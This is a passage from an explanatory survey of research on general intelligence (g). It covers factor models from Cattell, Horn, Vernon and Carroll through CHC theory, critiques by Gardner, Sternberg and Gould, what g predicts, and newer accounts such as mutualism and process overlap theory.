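If the theory is right, children with high fluid ability should go on to gain knowledge faster than others. Emilio Ferrer and John McArdle tested this in 2004 and concluded that fluid ability did not seem to be invested in crystallised abilities. *More than “just 1 g”?* (Sarraf, Woodley of Menie and colleagues, 2026) calls Ferrer and McArdle's study perhaps the most thorough test of the theory. Kees-Jan Kan and colleagues replied in 2011 that other influences, such as education, also contribute to knowledge. This is surely true, but it makes the theory harder to test, since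 a weak relation between fluid ability and later learning would no longer count against it.

### Horn's broad abilities without g

Cattell's student John Horn added more abilities to the original two. *Horn & Cattell (1966)* (2025), a reanalysis of data the two men published in 1966, shows how the list of abilities depends on the number of factors extracted. Three factors give fluid ability, crystallised ability and general speed. A fourth separates visual ability from fluid ability, and a fifth divides general speed into processing speed and fluency in retrieving things from memory. Horn's later model had eight "broad" abilities and about 80 narrower ones.

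Horn refused to add a general factor above the broad abilities, although this would have been easy because they all correlate positively. He regarded g as a statistical abstraction that corresponded to no single ability or mechanism in the brain. He also argued that the general factor is arbitrary if it changes whenever researchers change the tests.

Evidence on ageing supported Horn's case. In his model, fluid reasoning and short-term memory decline with age, while acquired knowledge and retrieval from long-term memory do not. An average of all four might stay almost the same between the ages of 30 and 60, so it would hide the changes that matter most to the person. This is a strong argument for reporting the abilities separately, but it doesn't explain why people of the same age who are good at one tend to be good at the others.

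Cattell took a middle position. He replaced Spearman's single g with several general capacities, namely fluid reasoning, memory, retrieval fluency and speed. He considered crystallised ability an acquired skill, but one so broad that it behaves like a general capacity.

### Vernon's two groups

The British psychologist Philip Vernon kept the general factor, g, at the top of his hierarchy of abilities. In *The Structure of Human Abilities* (1950), he removed g from the correlations between tests and found that the remaining correlations fell into two major groups: verbal-educational ability (v:ed), which included skill with numbers, and spatial-mechanical ability (k:m), which included practical and physical skills. Minor group factors such as number, mechanical information and manual skill were below these.

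Vernon's v:ed somewhat resembles crystallised ability, but k:m is not the same as fluid ability. Reasoning tests tend to share much with all the other tests, so extracting g first removes most of what a reasoning factor would contain.

In 2005 Wendy Johnson and Thomas Bouchard revived Vernon's scheme with three major groups: verbal, perceptual and image rotation. Their model fitted some datasets slightly better than its rivals. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence and robotics*, doubts that this is enough reason to prefer it. Johnson herself wrote in 2018 that "factor analysis spits back at us only what we put into it", and that the model had therefore not identified the mind's natural divisions any better than other models.

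### Carroll's three levels

By the 1980s psychologists had published hundreds of factor analyses that used different tests, methods and names for factors. John Carroll spent about a decade reanalysing some 460 datasets with one procedure. In each dataset he extracted factors from the correlations among the tests, then second-order factors from the correlations among those factors, as Thurstone had done, and repeated the step if the new factors were also correlated.

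*Human Cognitive Abilities* (1993) arranged the results in three levels, or "strata". The lowest contains narrow abilities such as induction, memory span and spelling. Each of these belongs mainly to one of eight broad abilities on the second level, and g is at the top. For example, a number-series test measures induction, which is part of fluid reasoning, and fluid reasoning depends on g. *The Psychologist* reports that Carroll found a general factor of the usual size even in datasets like those of Thurstone and Guilford.

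Carroll could not determine by computer whether the "reasoning" factor in one study was the same as the "induction" factor in another, so he compared the content of the tests and made what Kyllonen calls informed but subjective judgements. The three-level model therefore combines partial results from many studies, and nobody ever took all the tests in it.

Carroll was cautious about what factors mean. He thought that two uncorrelated tests probably involve different mental processes, but he was much more reluctant to conclude that two correlated tests involve the same process. He suspected that g had some biological basis, but he wrote after 1993 that nobody had yet proved g to be a "true ability" and that it might be a mathematical artefact.

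### The CHC model

Carroll's second level closely resembled Horn's list, and test publishers soon combined the two. *Carroll’s Three-Stratum (3S) Cognitive Ability Theory at 30 Years* (McGrew, 2023) gives an insider's account. Richard Woodcock, who developed a widely used test battery, brought Horn and Carroll together in Dallas in 1986. In 1999 he persuaded them to accept a joint name, Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, because several overlapping test projects needed a common vocabulary.

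McGrew, who worked with both Horn and Carroll, compares the combined Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory to an arranged marriage. Horn was complaining about the name within months, and Carroll was annoyed that people took it to mean the three men agreed. They had never settled whether g exists. McGrew now recommends the plural, "CHC theories".

These are the main broad abilities in the CHC model, which some researchers have since used to define AGI:

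| Broad ability | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Fluid reasoning (Gf) | Finding the rule in a pattern of shapes and choosing the missing piece |
| Crystallised ability, or comprehension-knowledge (Gc) | Naming common and uncommon objects in pictures |
| Short-term memory (Gsm) | Repeating a string of digits backwards |
| Long-term storage and retrieval (Glr) | Learning the names of invented cartoon characters |
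| Visual processing (Gv) | Working out what a folded sheet of paper will look like unfolded |
| Auditory processing (Ga) | Hearing separate speech sounds and saying the word they form |
| Processing speed (Gs) | Circling the two identical numbers in each row of six, against the clock |
| Reaction and decision speed (Gt) | Pressing a button as soon as a light comes on |
| Quantitative knowledge (Gq) | Calculating with fractions and decimals |
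| Reading and writing (Grw) | Spelling words |

The list of abilities is still changing. Later versions of the model add abilities such as touch and smell, and Kyllonen reports complaints that the list has grown too long for the evidence. Another complaint is that long-term storage and retrieval (Glr) combines recalling facts with producing new ideas, although only the second has much to do with creativity. A revision has since split Glr into two abilities, learning and retrieval fluency.

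Critics also found the evidence circular, because Woodcock's team had designed its tests to fit the theory and then cited the results as support for the theory. McGrew, who belonged to the team, accepts that this criticism was fair in the early years, but says that a later analysis of six test batteries, with more than 3,900 people, supported the CHC classification of 65 out of 66 tests. This evidence is better because it does not depend on one battery, though many modern batteries also follow the CHC model.

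### Two ways to connect g with a test

In a higher-order model, g influences a test only through a broad ability. Suppose that crystallised ability has a loading of 0.8 on g, and that a vocabulary test has a loading of 0.9 on crystallised ability. The test's loading on g is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and its variance divides as follows:

| Source | Calculation | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| g, acting through Gc | (0.8 × 0.9)² | 52% |
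| The part of Gc that is independent of g | 0.9² × (1 − 0.8²) | 29% |
| This test only, and error | 1 − 0.9² | 19% |

In a bifactor model, like the one Holzinger and Harman used in 1938, g and the group factor both act on the test directly. This model can reproduce the same split with a loading of 0.72 on g and 0.54 on a verbal factor, since 0.54² is 0.29. But this verbal factor is only what remains of verbal skill after removing g, whereas Gc in the higher-order model includes the influence of g.

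The two models are interchangeable for a single test but can make different predictions for several. For example, an added general-knowledge test might have a loading of 0.7 on Gc. In the higher-order model, 31% of its variance must then come from g and 18% from the rest of Gc, because the ratio between these two parts is the same for every test of Gc. The bifactor model doesn't fix this ratio, so 40% could come from g and 9% from the verbal factor. If a reasoning test has a loading of 0.6 on g, its predicted correlation with the general-knowledge test is 0.34 in the higher-order model and 0.38 in the bifactor model.

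Because of this extra freedom, a bifactor model never fits worse than the matching higher-order model. A slightly better fit is therefore poor evidence that g acts on tests directly. The same caution applies to bifactor models of AI scores.

The choice between a bifactor and a higher-order model can affect which abilities appear to exist. In May 2003, weeks before Carroll's death, he and McGrew analysed 46 tests taken by 1,618 people aged 14 to 19. When McGrew completed the work in 2022, a bifactor model gave a general factor, with loadings from 0.25 to 0.86, and ten group factors. Two of these were speed factors, one for simple mental tasks and one for reading, writing and arithmetic. In the higher-order model the two speed factors correlated negatively, which made little sense, so McGrew merged them.

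McGrew thinks the results favour Carroll's model over Horn's. They show that a large general factor fits the data, but fitting the factor again cannot settle whether it is an ability, which is what Horn denied. He never denied the correlations among the broad abilities that the factor summarises.

The higher-order model is useful for studying how g might affect schoolwork. In *Beyond individual tests*, Caemmerer, Reynolds and Keith (2023) report that g had large indirect effects on young people's mathematics and writing, meaning that in the model g affects these skills through more specific abilities.

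### Is fluid reasoning the same as g?

In the 1980s the Swedish psychologist Jan-Eric Gustafsson found that the fluid factor was hard to distinguish from g. If the two are identical, the three-level model doesn't need a separate fluid factor, and Spearman was nearly right to look for g in tests of reasoning.

Studies conflict on whether fluid reasoning is the broad ability most closely related to g. Sarraf and colleagues cite a large study from 2020 in which fluid reasoning had the highest loading on g of any broad ability, and g left no statistically significant part of it unexplained. But in the higher-order version of McGrew's analysis, fluid reasoning loaded at 0.83, below crystallised ability (0.89), reading and writing (0.88), quantitative knowledge (0.88) and working memory (0.85). How researchers sort the tests may explain some of the disagreement. McGrew grouped two number-reasoning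 tests with quantitative knowledge in his bifactor model, whereas Carroll had treated quantitative reasoning as part of fluid ability.

Vocabulary and general knowledge tests usually load more highly on g than reasoning puzzles do, even in studies where the fluid factor matches g almost perfectly. Sarraf and colleagues call this a paradox, but the multiplication above shows how both can be true. Suppose fluid reasoning loads 1.0 on g and a puzzle test loads 0.65 on fluid reasoning. The puzzle test then loads 0.65 on g. If crystallised ability loads only 0.85 on g but vocabulary loads 0.9 on crystallised ability, vocabulary loads 0.77 on g.

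It is still unclear why vocabulary tests measure their broad ability so well. Sarraf and colleagues plausibly suggest that almost any wide selection of words will show how much a person has learned, while one kind of puzzle covers only a small part of reasoning. Their further proposal that there are two separate general factors with different evolutionary histories is much more speculative.

A high correlation between fluid reasoning and g among people of similar age would not prove that they are the same thing. If they were the same, most people's g would fall from early adulthood onwards while their vocabulary, one of the best single measures of g, held steady.

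### Do different batteries measure the same g?

Horn's charge that g changes with the tests can be checked directly. *Just one g* (Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues, 2004) used data from 436 adults in a study of twins raised apart, including some of the twins' spouses and relatives. Over six days, the participants took 42 tests from three batteries: the Comprehensive Ability Battery (which Cattell had helped to design), an expanded version of a battery from Hawaii, and the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale.

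The researchers fitted a higher-order model to each battery separately, then joined the three models to estimate the correlations between their general factors, which were 0.99, 0.99 and 1.00. These factors exclude measurement error and whatever is specific to one test, so people's actual total scores would agree less closely.

The broad factors differed much more between batteries. Cattell's battery produced no distinct spatial factor, and the Hawaiian one produced no distinct verbal factor, yet their general factors were practically identical. This similarity between the general factors also held when the researchers changed which tests belonged to which broad factor.

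The loadings of single tests were less consistent. The three vocabulary tests loaded on g at 0.81 or 0.82. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern puzzle that many psychologists regard as the best single measure of g, loaded at 0.67, but this version was unusual because people saw it on slides without a time limit. Johnson and colleagues also describe a 1987 study in which Robert Thorndike inserted the same 17 tests into six batteries. The tests' g loadings in one battery correlated with their loadings in another at between 0.52 and 0.94, with a median of 0.83.

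*Still just 1 g* (2008) repeated the main comparison with 500 Dutch seamen and five batteries that had many tests of perception and dexterity but few verbal ones. The general factors correlated at 0.95 or more, except in comparisons with the Cattell Culture Fair Test, where the lowest correlation was 0.77. That test consists of just four similar sets of pattern puzzles, so its general factor probably includes skill at that kind of puzzle as well as g.

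Researchers now rely on these findings. *Investigating robust associations between functional connectivity based on graph theory*, a study of brain networks, calculates g from different tests in each of four samples, provided each set is broad enough.

The agreement between batteries answers Horn's charge that g is arbitrary, at least for broad batteries, but it does not show that g is a cause. Two price indices based on different but equally varied shopping baskets also rise and fall together. Thomson's model would produce the same agreement if each battery drew on enough of a person's bonds.

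### Weaker correlations at higher ability

The discussion so far has treated g as equally important for everyone, but Spearman suspected in 1927 that abilities correlate less among able people, which would make g less important for them. Psychologists call this ability differentiation. If it is real, a single IQ score is less informative about an able person, who may be excellent with words and only average with shapes.

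Researchers can easily produce this pattern by mistake. If a vocabulary test is too easy, the best readers will all get nearly full marks. Their scores will then hardly differ, so they will correlate only weakly with scores on other tests, even if these readers' underlying abilities are as closely related as anyone's. A test that is too hard instead lowers correlations among the less able.

*Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022), a systematic review by Moritz Breit and colleagues, covered 51 studies that met its methodological standards, with 264,300 participants in total. Most of the results supported ability differentiation in both children and adults, with effects large enough to matter in practice. A few studies of children and adolescents also found that ability differentiation grew stronger with age.

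The review found less support for the idea that children's abilities separate as they grow up. Thurstone's comparison of eighth-graders with adults had pointed to such a separation, but his adults were selected students. The review found some evidence that abilities instead become more closely correlated in adolescence, but the effects were negligible. In old age, abilities did become more closely correlated.

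*Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g*, based on 17,979 American children, argues that if children put their effort into particular school subjects, the effect should appear in their abilities in those subjects rather than in g, where researchers have been looking for it. This resembles Cattell's investment theory, with effort and interest taking the place of fluid ability.

In *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan*, a new analysis of the Wechsler tests, Breit, Brunner and colleagues (2025) described the existing evidence on differentiation by ability and age as inconclusive, a more cautious conclusion than that of the 2022 review. Correlations between tests are probably weaker among able people, but this pattern may not appear in every battery.

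## Gardner, Sternberg and Gould against a single intelligence, 1981 to the present

Horn and Carroll argued about g mostly in front of other specialists, but three better-known critics reached the public. In *The Mismeasure of Man* (1981), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that g is a mathematical summary that psychologists had mistaken for a real thing. Howard Gardner, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed seven separate intelligences in *Frames of Mind* (1983). Robert Sternberg, then at Yale, argued from the mid-1980s that IQ tests miss creative and practical ability.

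Gardner and Sternberg objected mainly to the choice of tests. If every test in a battery resembles schoolwork, the positive manifold might only show that people who are good at one kind of schoolwork are good at others. Researchers can check this by adding tests that don't resemble schoolwork. Gould questioned what the general factor means, so new tests could not settle his objection.

### Gardner's criteria

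Gardner defined an intelligence as a potential to process information in ways that help people solve problems or make things their culture values. Instead of starting from test scores, he searched neurology, anthropology and other fields for capacities that met eight criteria. *The Theory of Multiple Intelligences*, a chapter by Davis, Christodoulou, Seider and Gardner (2011), lists these criteria.

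By Gardner's criteria, a separate intelligence should be much stronger or weaker than other capacities in some people, such as stroke patients, prodigies or savants. It should have its own basis in the brain, a distinct course of development and an evolutionary history, with forerunners in other species. People should be able to express it in symbols, such as writing or musical notation. It should have an identifiable core of mental operations, and evidence from laboratory experiments and psychometric tests should support it.

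| Intelligence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Linguistic | Understanding and producing speech and writing |
| Logical-mathematical | Calculation, proof and abstract problems |
| Spatial | Recognising and manipulating spatial images |
| Musical | Producing, remembering and interpreting patterns of sound |
| Bodily-kinesthetic | Using one's body to solve problems or make things |
| Interpersonal | Understanding other people's moods and intentions |
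| Intrapersonal | Understanding one's own |
| Naturalist | Telling apart plants, animals, rocks or weather patterns |

Gardner added the last of these in the mid-1990s. He has considered an "existential" intelligence for big questions about life and death but has not added it to the list. He rejects a separate intelligence for humour, which he thinks combines logical and interpersonal skill. He also rejects one for attention, because attention isn't tied to any particular content.

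Applying the criteria takes much judgement. Brain damage can destroy the ability to recognise faces while leaving most other abilities intact, yet Gardner left face recognition off his list because he did not think it mattered enough within a culture. The philosopher John White objected that a psychologist with a different background would have chosen other criteria and found other intelligences. Davis and colleagues defend the criteria as systematic but concede "a certain degree of subjectivity".

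### Savants and selective impairments

The Russian composer Vissarion Shebalin had great difficulty speaking and understanding speech after a stroke in 1959, but he later completed his fifth symphony. Some autistic savants who score far below average on IQ tests can name the day of the week for almost any date. In a 1978 survey by the psychologist Bernard Rimland, parents reported special abilities in 531 of 5,400 autistic children.

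Shebalin's case is strong evidence that composing does not depend on all of the brain systems that language needs. We can infer much less from it about g, which describes how abilities vary together across a population. A car's brakes can fail while its engine still runs, but among a mix of cheap and expensive cars, those with better engines will tend to have better brakes.

Uneven abilities are also common when g is strong. If two tests correlate at 0.5, about one in six of the people in the bottom tenth on one test will be above average on the other. Savants have far more uneven abilities than this, and a theory of how the mind works has to explain them, but they are too rare to have much effect on a correlation calculated from thousands of people.

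Believers in g can also accept what Gardner now calls his two main claims, that everyone has all the intelligences and that no two people have exactly the same profile. Gardner disagrees with them only when he adds that the intelligences are relatively independent, so that a high level of one is a poor predictor of the others.

### Testing the list

Visser tested this claim on 200 people in her thesis, *Beyond g*. Each person took two tests for every intelligence on Gardner's list and a separate test of general ability. The scores showed a positive manifold and a large general factor. The tests with the highest loadings were a test of mathematical reasoning and a classification task meant to measure naturalist intelligence, which Gardner had added last.

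All the purely cognitive tests correlated significantly with general ability, but the musical and bodily tests and one of the intrapersonal tests did not. Visser published the study in 2006 with Michael Ashton and Philip A. Vernon (not the Vernon who proposed the 1950 hierarchy). They reported that the linguistic, logical, spatial, naturalist and interpersonal tests loaded substantially on g.

Gardner was therefore wrong that about five of his eight intelligences are independent, at least as these tests measured them, and closer to right about the other three. Many psychologists would call musical and athletic ability talents and keep the word "intelligence" for the rest. They are free to do so, but their reason can't be that these abilities don't correlate with the others, because that would make the positive manifold true by definition.

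Gardner replied that the researchers had used the wrong kind of test. *The Science of Multiple Intelligences Theory* (Gardner and Moran, 2006), a reply to another critic, describes the "intelligence-fair" tests he wanted instead, which measure an ability in its natural setting. They would assess bodily intelligence through movement and interpersonal intelligence through real social contact. Written tests of these abilities also measure reading, which could by itself make the scores correlate.

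This is a reasonable worry, but Visser had included non-verbal measures for most of the intelligences. Gardner also had little evidence of his own. In the 1980s he and his colleagues developed games and activities for preschool children in Project Spectrum and found distinct profiles in children as young as three. But the groups were small and selected, and distinct profiles don't show that abilities are independent. Ana, in the invented table of test scores, has a distinct profile even though all the tests in that table correlate.

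Gardner later decided not to work on tests, because they are expensive and may lead adults to label a child as "music smart" or "interpersonally stupid". This choice is defensible for an educator, but it left his theory's central claim without a test he would accept.

Gardner and his colleagues have suggested that a test of his theory might look for higher correlations between skills that belong to the same intelligence, such as rhythm and melody, than between skills from different ones. But the CHC model predicts the same pattern, because tests of the same broad ability share that ability as well as g. Gardner and Moran add that correlations between intelligences might come from people with "searchlight" profiles, whose intelligences are of similar strength. If so, Gardner's theory could accommodate either high or low correlations between intelligences, and it would be hard to say what result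 would count against it.

Gardner has never denied that g exists. Davis and colleagues suggest that it may reflect speed, motivation or the ability to follow instructions. They also say that every kind of intellectual work requires attention. If people differ in how well they pay attention, that alone would make their scores on very different tasks correlate. *Medusa grabs IQ from jaws of Scylla*, a Times Higher Education review of a book of Gardner's essays, fairly asks what separates him from the psychologists he criticises, since they accept specific abilities too.

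### Sternberg's three abilities

Sternberg stayed closer to conventional psychology. He wrote tests, gave them to large groups and factor-analysed the results. *The Theory of Successful Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2005) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals in life within one's own society. Achieving these goals takes analytical ability to judge ideas, creative ability to come up with them, and practical ability to carry them out and persuade others of their worth.

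Sternberg's Triarchic Abilities Test has three multiple-choice parts and one essay for each of three abilities: analytical, creative and practical. In one analytical part, students continue a series of numbers. In a creative part, they solve analogies while pretending that something absurd is true, for example that money falls off trees. In a practical part, they plan routes on a map of an amusement park.

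In a study of 326 high-school students, the test gave three uncorrelated factors, as Sternberg had hoped. But he reports that the multiple-choice parts correlated substantially with one another and only weakly with the essays, and that including the essays made the factors uncorrelated. Some of the apparent separation between abilities may therefore reflect the difference between answering multiple-choice questions and writing essays. In addition, the students' schools had identified all of them as gifted, and such selection lowers correlations.

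A larger study used only the multiple-choice parts, with 3,252 students in the United States, Finland and Spain. Three correlated factors fitted the scores better than a single general factor. Thurstone's primary abilities were also correlated, which allowed for a general factor above them.

### Tacit knowledge

Sternberg's best-known evidence concerns tacit knowledge, which people need to do well in a particular setting but are not taught and often can't put into words. *Tacit Knowledge and Practical Intelligence* (Hedlund, Antonakis and Sternberg, 2002) gives the example of an army officer with an interfering superior. The officer learned to solve most problems himself and ask for help only when he needed it, which gave his superior fewer chances to interfere.

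To measure this kind of knowledge, researchers describe a realistic problem and ask people to rate possible solutions. In a test for salespeople, for instance, the problem is how to sell an overstocked photocopier. People usually score well if their ratings resemble those of experts.

Scores on tests of tacit knowledge for different occupations correlate with one another at about 0.5, which suggests that practical ability might have a general factor of its own. The scores correlated with salaries, sales and performance ratings, but in several studies they had almost no correlation with verbal reasoning. Among business executives, they explained 32% of the variance in a management exercise beyond what an IQ test explained. Among military leaders, they explained only an additional 4 to 6% of the variance in leadership ratings.

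In rural Kenya, Sternberg and his colleagues tested 85 children on their knowledge of herbal medicines, which children there used about once a week on themselves or others. The scores did not correlate with a fluid reasoning test and correlated negatively with vocabulary tests. Sternberg's explanation is that some families prepared their children for village life and others for school, so children who learned more of one learned less of the other. He suggests that g may partly be a product of Western schooling, in which children study many subjects at once.

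The Kenyan result is a good reason not to judge a child's competence from a vocabulary test. But it is weak evidence about g in general, because it comes from one small group and one kind of local knowledge. The 97 samples from 31 non-Western countries mentioned earlier had a general factor of about the usual size, although many of the people tested had also been to school.

In *Dissecting practical intelligence theory* (2003), Linda Gottfredson, a psychologist at the University of Delaware, concluded that the case for a separate practical intelligence "collapses" on close examination. She accused Sternberg's team of ignoring contrary evidence and reporting results selectively. She also argued that a few poorly documented studies of five occupations could not overturn g as the only highly general mental ability, whatever they found.

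Sternberg replied in the same volume of the journal *Intelligence*, defending his whole research programme, which included experiments on reasoning and teaching as well as studies of tacit knowledge. In 2005 he still maintained that neither academic nor practical ability has a truly general factor, and that each factor is "general only across a limited range of measuring instruments".

Gottfredson's complaint about selective reporting has some support in publications by Sternberg's team. Hedlund and colleagues list two studies in which practical tests correlated with general ability at 0.25, one of them a study of military leaders. Three years later Sternberg wrote simply that scores on tacit-knowledge tests do not correlate with those on conventional intelligence tests. Executives and army officers are also selected groups, which could partly explain the low correlations.

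Employers use similar tests, called situational judgement tests, which provide evidence from outside Sternberg's team. In 2007 Michael McDaniel and colleagues pooled many studies of these tests and found an average correlation with general ability of about 0.3. The tests also slightly improved predictions of job performance. So practical judgement probably includes something that IQ tests miss, but there is little reason to think it is a second general intelligence as important as the first.

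### Gould and reification

Gould's main charge was reification, the mistake of treating an abstraction as a thing. He argued that Spearman had calculated a number that summarised a table of correlations and had then looked for it in the brain, and that others had decided it was inborn and ranked people by it.

Gould pointed out that correlations need not have an interesting common cause. Over the previous ten years his age, the population of Mexico, the price of Swiss cheese, his pet turtle's weight and the average distance between galaxies had all increased, so they all correlated positively. A strong first component would summarise these figures well without corresponding to anything in the world. He added that Thurstone had made g disappear by rotating the axes, and that a real thing would not disappear under a different but equally good calculation.

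The example is a fair warning but a poor comparison with g, because all five quantities correlate simply because they rose during the same decade. Test scores correlate among people of the same age, in hundreds of separate datasets, so the correlations need some explanation, even if it isn't a single ability. The argument from rotation is even weaker, because when the rotated factors correlate, as the Thurstones found in schoolchildren, the general factor reappears at the second level of analysis.

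Arthur Jensen replied in 1982 that Gould was attacking a position psychologists did not hold. Scientists often propose things they can't see, such as genes before anyone knew about DNA, and then test what follows from them. Carroll argued in 1995 that factor analysis was a way to form and test hypotheses, and that Gould had paid too little attention to how the methods had developed since Thurstone.

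These replies work for careful psychologists such as Carroll, but not for Goddard and Terman. Gould's history was also controversial. Gardner (2024), in *The "Science" of Human Intelligence*, quotes a recent textbook's accusation that Gould got many facts "just plain wrong" and refused to correct them. Gardner, a friend of Gould's, didn't answer the accusation in detail. He described his own theory as a work of synthesis rather than science.

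Test scores could be useful even if Gould was right about reification, because g could predict outcomes without being a real thing. A credit score, for example, is a weighted sum of facts about someone's debts and payments. Lenders use it because it predicts who will repay, though nobody thinks it exists inside the borrower.

### What general scores predict

General intelligence scores predict school results well. In 2007 Ian Deary and colleagues compared the test scores of more than 70,000 English children at age 11 with their national examination results at 16. The general factor in the tests correlated at 0.81 with the general factor in the examinations. The test factor explained 59% of the variance in mathematics results but only 18% in art and design.

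Predictions of job performance are weaker and more disputed. In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated that general ability tests correlate with job performance at 0.51, a figure that psychologists and employers quoted for more than twenty years. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues reduced the estimate to 0.31, mainly by changing a statistical correction.

Suppose a company compares its employees' test scores with their supervisors' ratings and finds a correlation of 0.25. Supervisors often disagree, so the ratings might have a reliability of only 0.60. Correcting for this gives 0.25 / √0.60, or about 0.32.

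The next correction deals with range restriction, the weakening of correlations in a selected group, such as employees whom the company hired for their high scores. The standard formula is

r (applicants) = U × r / √(1 + r² × (U² − 1)),

where U is the standard deviation of scores among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees. If U is 1.5, the correlation of 0.32 becomes 0.45.

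This makes sense if the company used the test to choose its staff. But in most of the studies, researchers tested people already in the job, whom the employer had usually hired in other ways. Sackett and colleagues argued that range restriction in such studies is generally small, and that earlier researchers had applied a large correction to all studies without good evidence for it. Without that correction, the estimate in the example stays at 0.32.

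In-Sue Oh and other critics replied that current employees can be a restricted group even if they never took the test, since interviews and qualifications also select for ability. If so, 0.31 is too low. But Sackett and a different group of colleagues found an average of 0.22 in studies from this century. The older figure came largely from data collected before 1980, when more of the jobs were in manufacturing.

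For employers, a correlation of 0.51 means that someone in the top half of applicants on the test has about a 67% chance of being in the top half for performance. With 0.31, the chance is 60%. General ability remains a useful predictor, but Sackett and colleagues no longer ranked it among the very best, and they put structured interviews first at 0.42. The lower estimate reduces the practical value of g but doesn't affect the evidence that the factor exists, which comes from the correlations between mental tests.

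### What specific abilities add

Specific abilities would be of little practical interest if they added nothing to predictions based on g. In the 1990s, Malcolm Ree and colleagues used a battery of tests to predict US Air Force recruits' performance in seven jobs, and found that the specific parts of the scores added very little to the general factor.

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in 1971, gives specific abilities a larger role. Its researchers found exceptionally able children by giving them the SAT, an American college entrance test, at about age 12, and followed them for decades. In 2007 Gregory Park, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow reported on 2,409 of them after more than 25 years. For each person they calculated a "level", the sum of the mathematical and verbal scores, and a "tilt", the mathematical score minus the verbal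 one.

Suppose one child scores 650 in mathematics and 450 on the verbal section, and another scores the reverse. Both have a total of 1,100, but their tilts are +200 and −200. Tilt resembles the second factor in Thurstone's four-test example, which contrasted words with shapes.

Level of ability predicted how likely people were to achieve something notable, and tilt predicted the field. People whose abilities tilted towards mathematics were more likely to obtain patents or academic posts in science and engineering, while those whose abilities tilted towards words were more likely to publish novels or teach in the humanities. Even so, many of the future novelists had been far better at mathematics than most children their age.

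The two sets of results are compatible because Ree's team studied how well people did in a job they already had, while Park's team studied which field people ended up in. Someone who is good at everything still has to choose a field, and will often choose the one they are best at. The children in the long study also all had very high scores, which makes differences in specific abilities easier to see. Tilt may partly reflect interest, since a 12-year-old who loves mathematics will probably practise it more.

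Spatial ability improves on predictions made from SAT scores alone. In 2013 Harrison Kell and colleagues examined the patents and publications of 563 participants who had taken both the SAT and spatial tests as adolescents. The two SAT scores accounted for 10.8% of the variance in these outcomes, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.6%. The SAT has no spatial section, so a search for talented children that relies on it will overlook some future engineers and inventors.

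## New explanations of why abilities correlate, 2006 to 2026

General test scores are useful predictors whatever makes abilities correlate. For most of the twentieth century, psychologists could explain the correlations by a single general cause or by Thomson's overlapping bonds. Two newer theories, like Thomson's, don't assume a general ability. According to mutualism, separate abilities correlate because they help one another grow. According to process overlap theory, tests correlate because they need some of the same mental processes, mainly those that control attention. Both theories can reproduce the usual correlations between tests, so only other kinds of evidence could show which is right.

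### Abilities that help one another grow

In 2006 van der Maas and colleagues borrowed a model from ecology. If some lakes in a district do better than others on every measure, from water quality to the variety of plants and fish, a biologist could explain this without a general factor for lakes, because improvements in one part of an ecosystem often benefit the rest. Something similar may happen in a child's mind. Better short-term memory, for example, helps a child develop better strategies, which in turn make memory more efficient.

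The model describes the growth of each ability with the equation

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢxᵢ(Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ)/Kᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. Kᵢ is the limit it would reach without help, which might depend on the brain areas involved, and aᵢ sets the speed of growth. Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i. The first half of the equation describes growth that levels off as the ability approaches its limit. The second half adds the help from all the other abilities.

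Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. Dividing by aᵢxᵢ and multiplying by Kᵢ then gives

xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ.

An adult's level of an ability is therefore that ability's own limit plus the help it gets from the others. Suppose the only abilities are vocabulary and reasoning, and each helps the other with a strength of 0.5. A person with limits of 12 for vocabulary and 6 for reasoning ends up at 20 and 16, since 20 = 12 + 0.5 × 16 and 16 = 6 + 0.5 × 20. The vocabulary limit is twice the reasoning limit, but the final vocabulary level is only a quarter higher than the final reasoning level.

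For any strength of help m, solving the two equations gives

x₁ = (K₁ + mK₂)/(1 − m²) and x₂ = (K₂ + mK₁)/(1 − m²).

Both abilities now depend on both limits. If the limits are unrelated and equally variable across people, the correlation between the two abilities is

r = 2m/(1 + m²).

If two abilities help each other grow with a strength of 0.5, their correlation is 0.8. At a strength of 0.2 the correlation is about 0.38, and without any help it is zero. The strength must be below 1, because otherwise both abilities would grow forever.

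With more abilities, much weaker help between them is enough to make them correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose limits were unrelated, and set the help between each pair at only 0.05. The abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a single factor fitted the scores well. The correlations stayed positive even when the help varied so much that about a fifth of the links were harmful.

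The model can also produce group factors. In another simulation, the 16 abilities formed four groups, and each ability helped the growth of others with a strength of 0.08 within its group and 0.02 outside it. This produced four correlated factors with a general factor above them. The correlations work out to only about 0.25 within groups and 0.13 between them, so these effects would have to be stronger to match a real test battery.

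In this model, two people can have the same high general score, one because of high limits for memory and the other because of high limits for language. Similarly, an ability may have a high loading on g because it helps many others or because many others help it.

Mutualism has trouble explaining why tests with higher g loadings tend to be more heritable. The simulations reproduced this pattern only after the researchers added weak correlations, of 0.01 to 0.09, between the genetic influences on different limits. These correlations bring back a little of the common cause that the model was meant to replace.

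Van der Maas and colleagues wrote that the best way to refute mutualism would be to find a variable that correlates perfectly with g, and nobody has found one. A strong general factor in infants would also count against the model, which assumes that abilities start out unrelated. Correlations between tests seem to be low in the first year of life, although infant tests measure rather different things. But if abilities keep helping each other develop, one might expect the correlations to keep rising through childhood, and studies have not consistently found this.

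### Process overlap theory

While mutualism explains the correlations by a person's history, Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, explain them by what happens during a test. They argue that almost every test requires some executive processes, such as keeping a goal in mind, ignoring distractions and suppressing an obvious but wrong answer. Each test also requires processes specific to its material, such as words or shapes.

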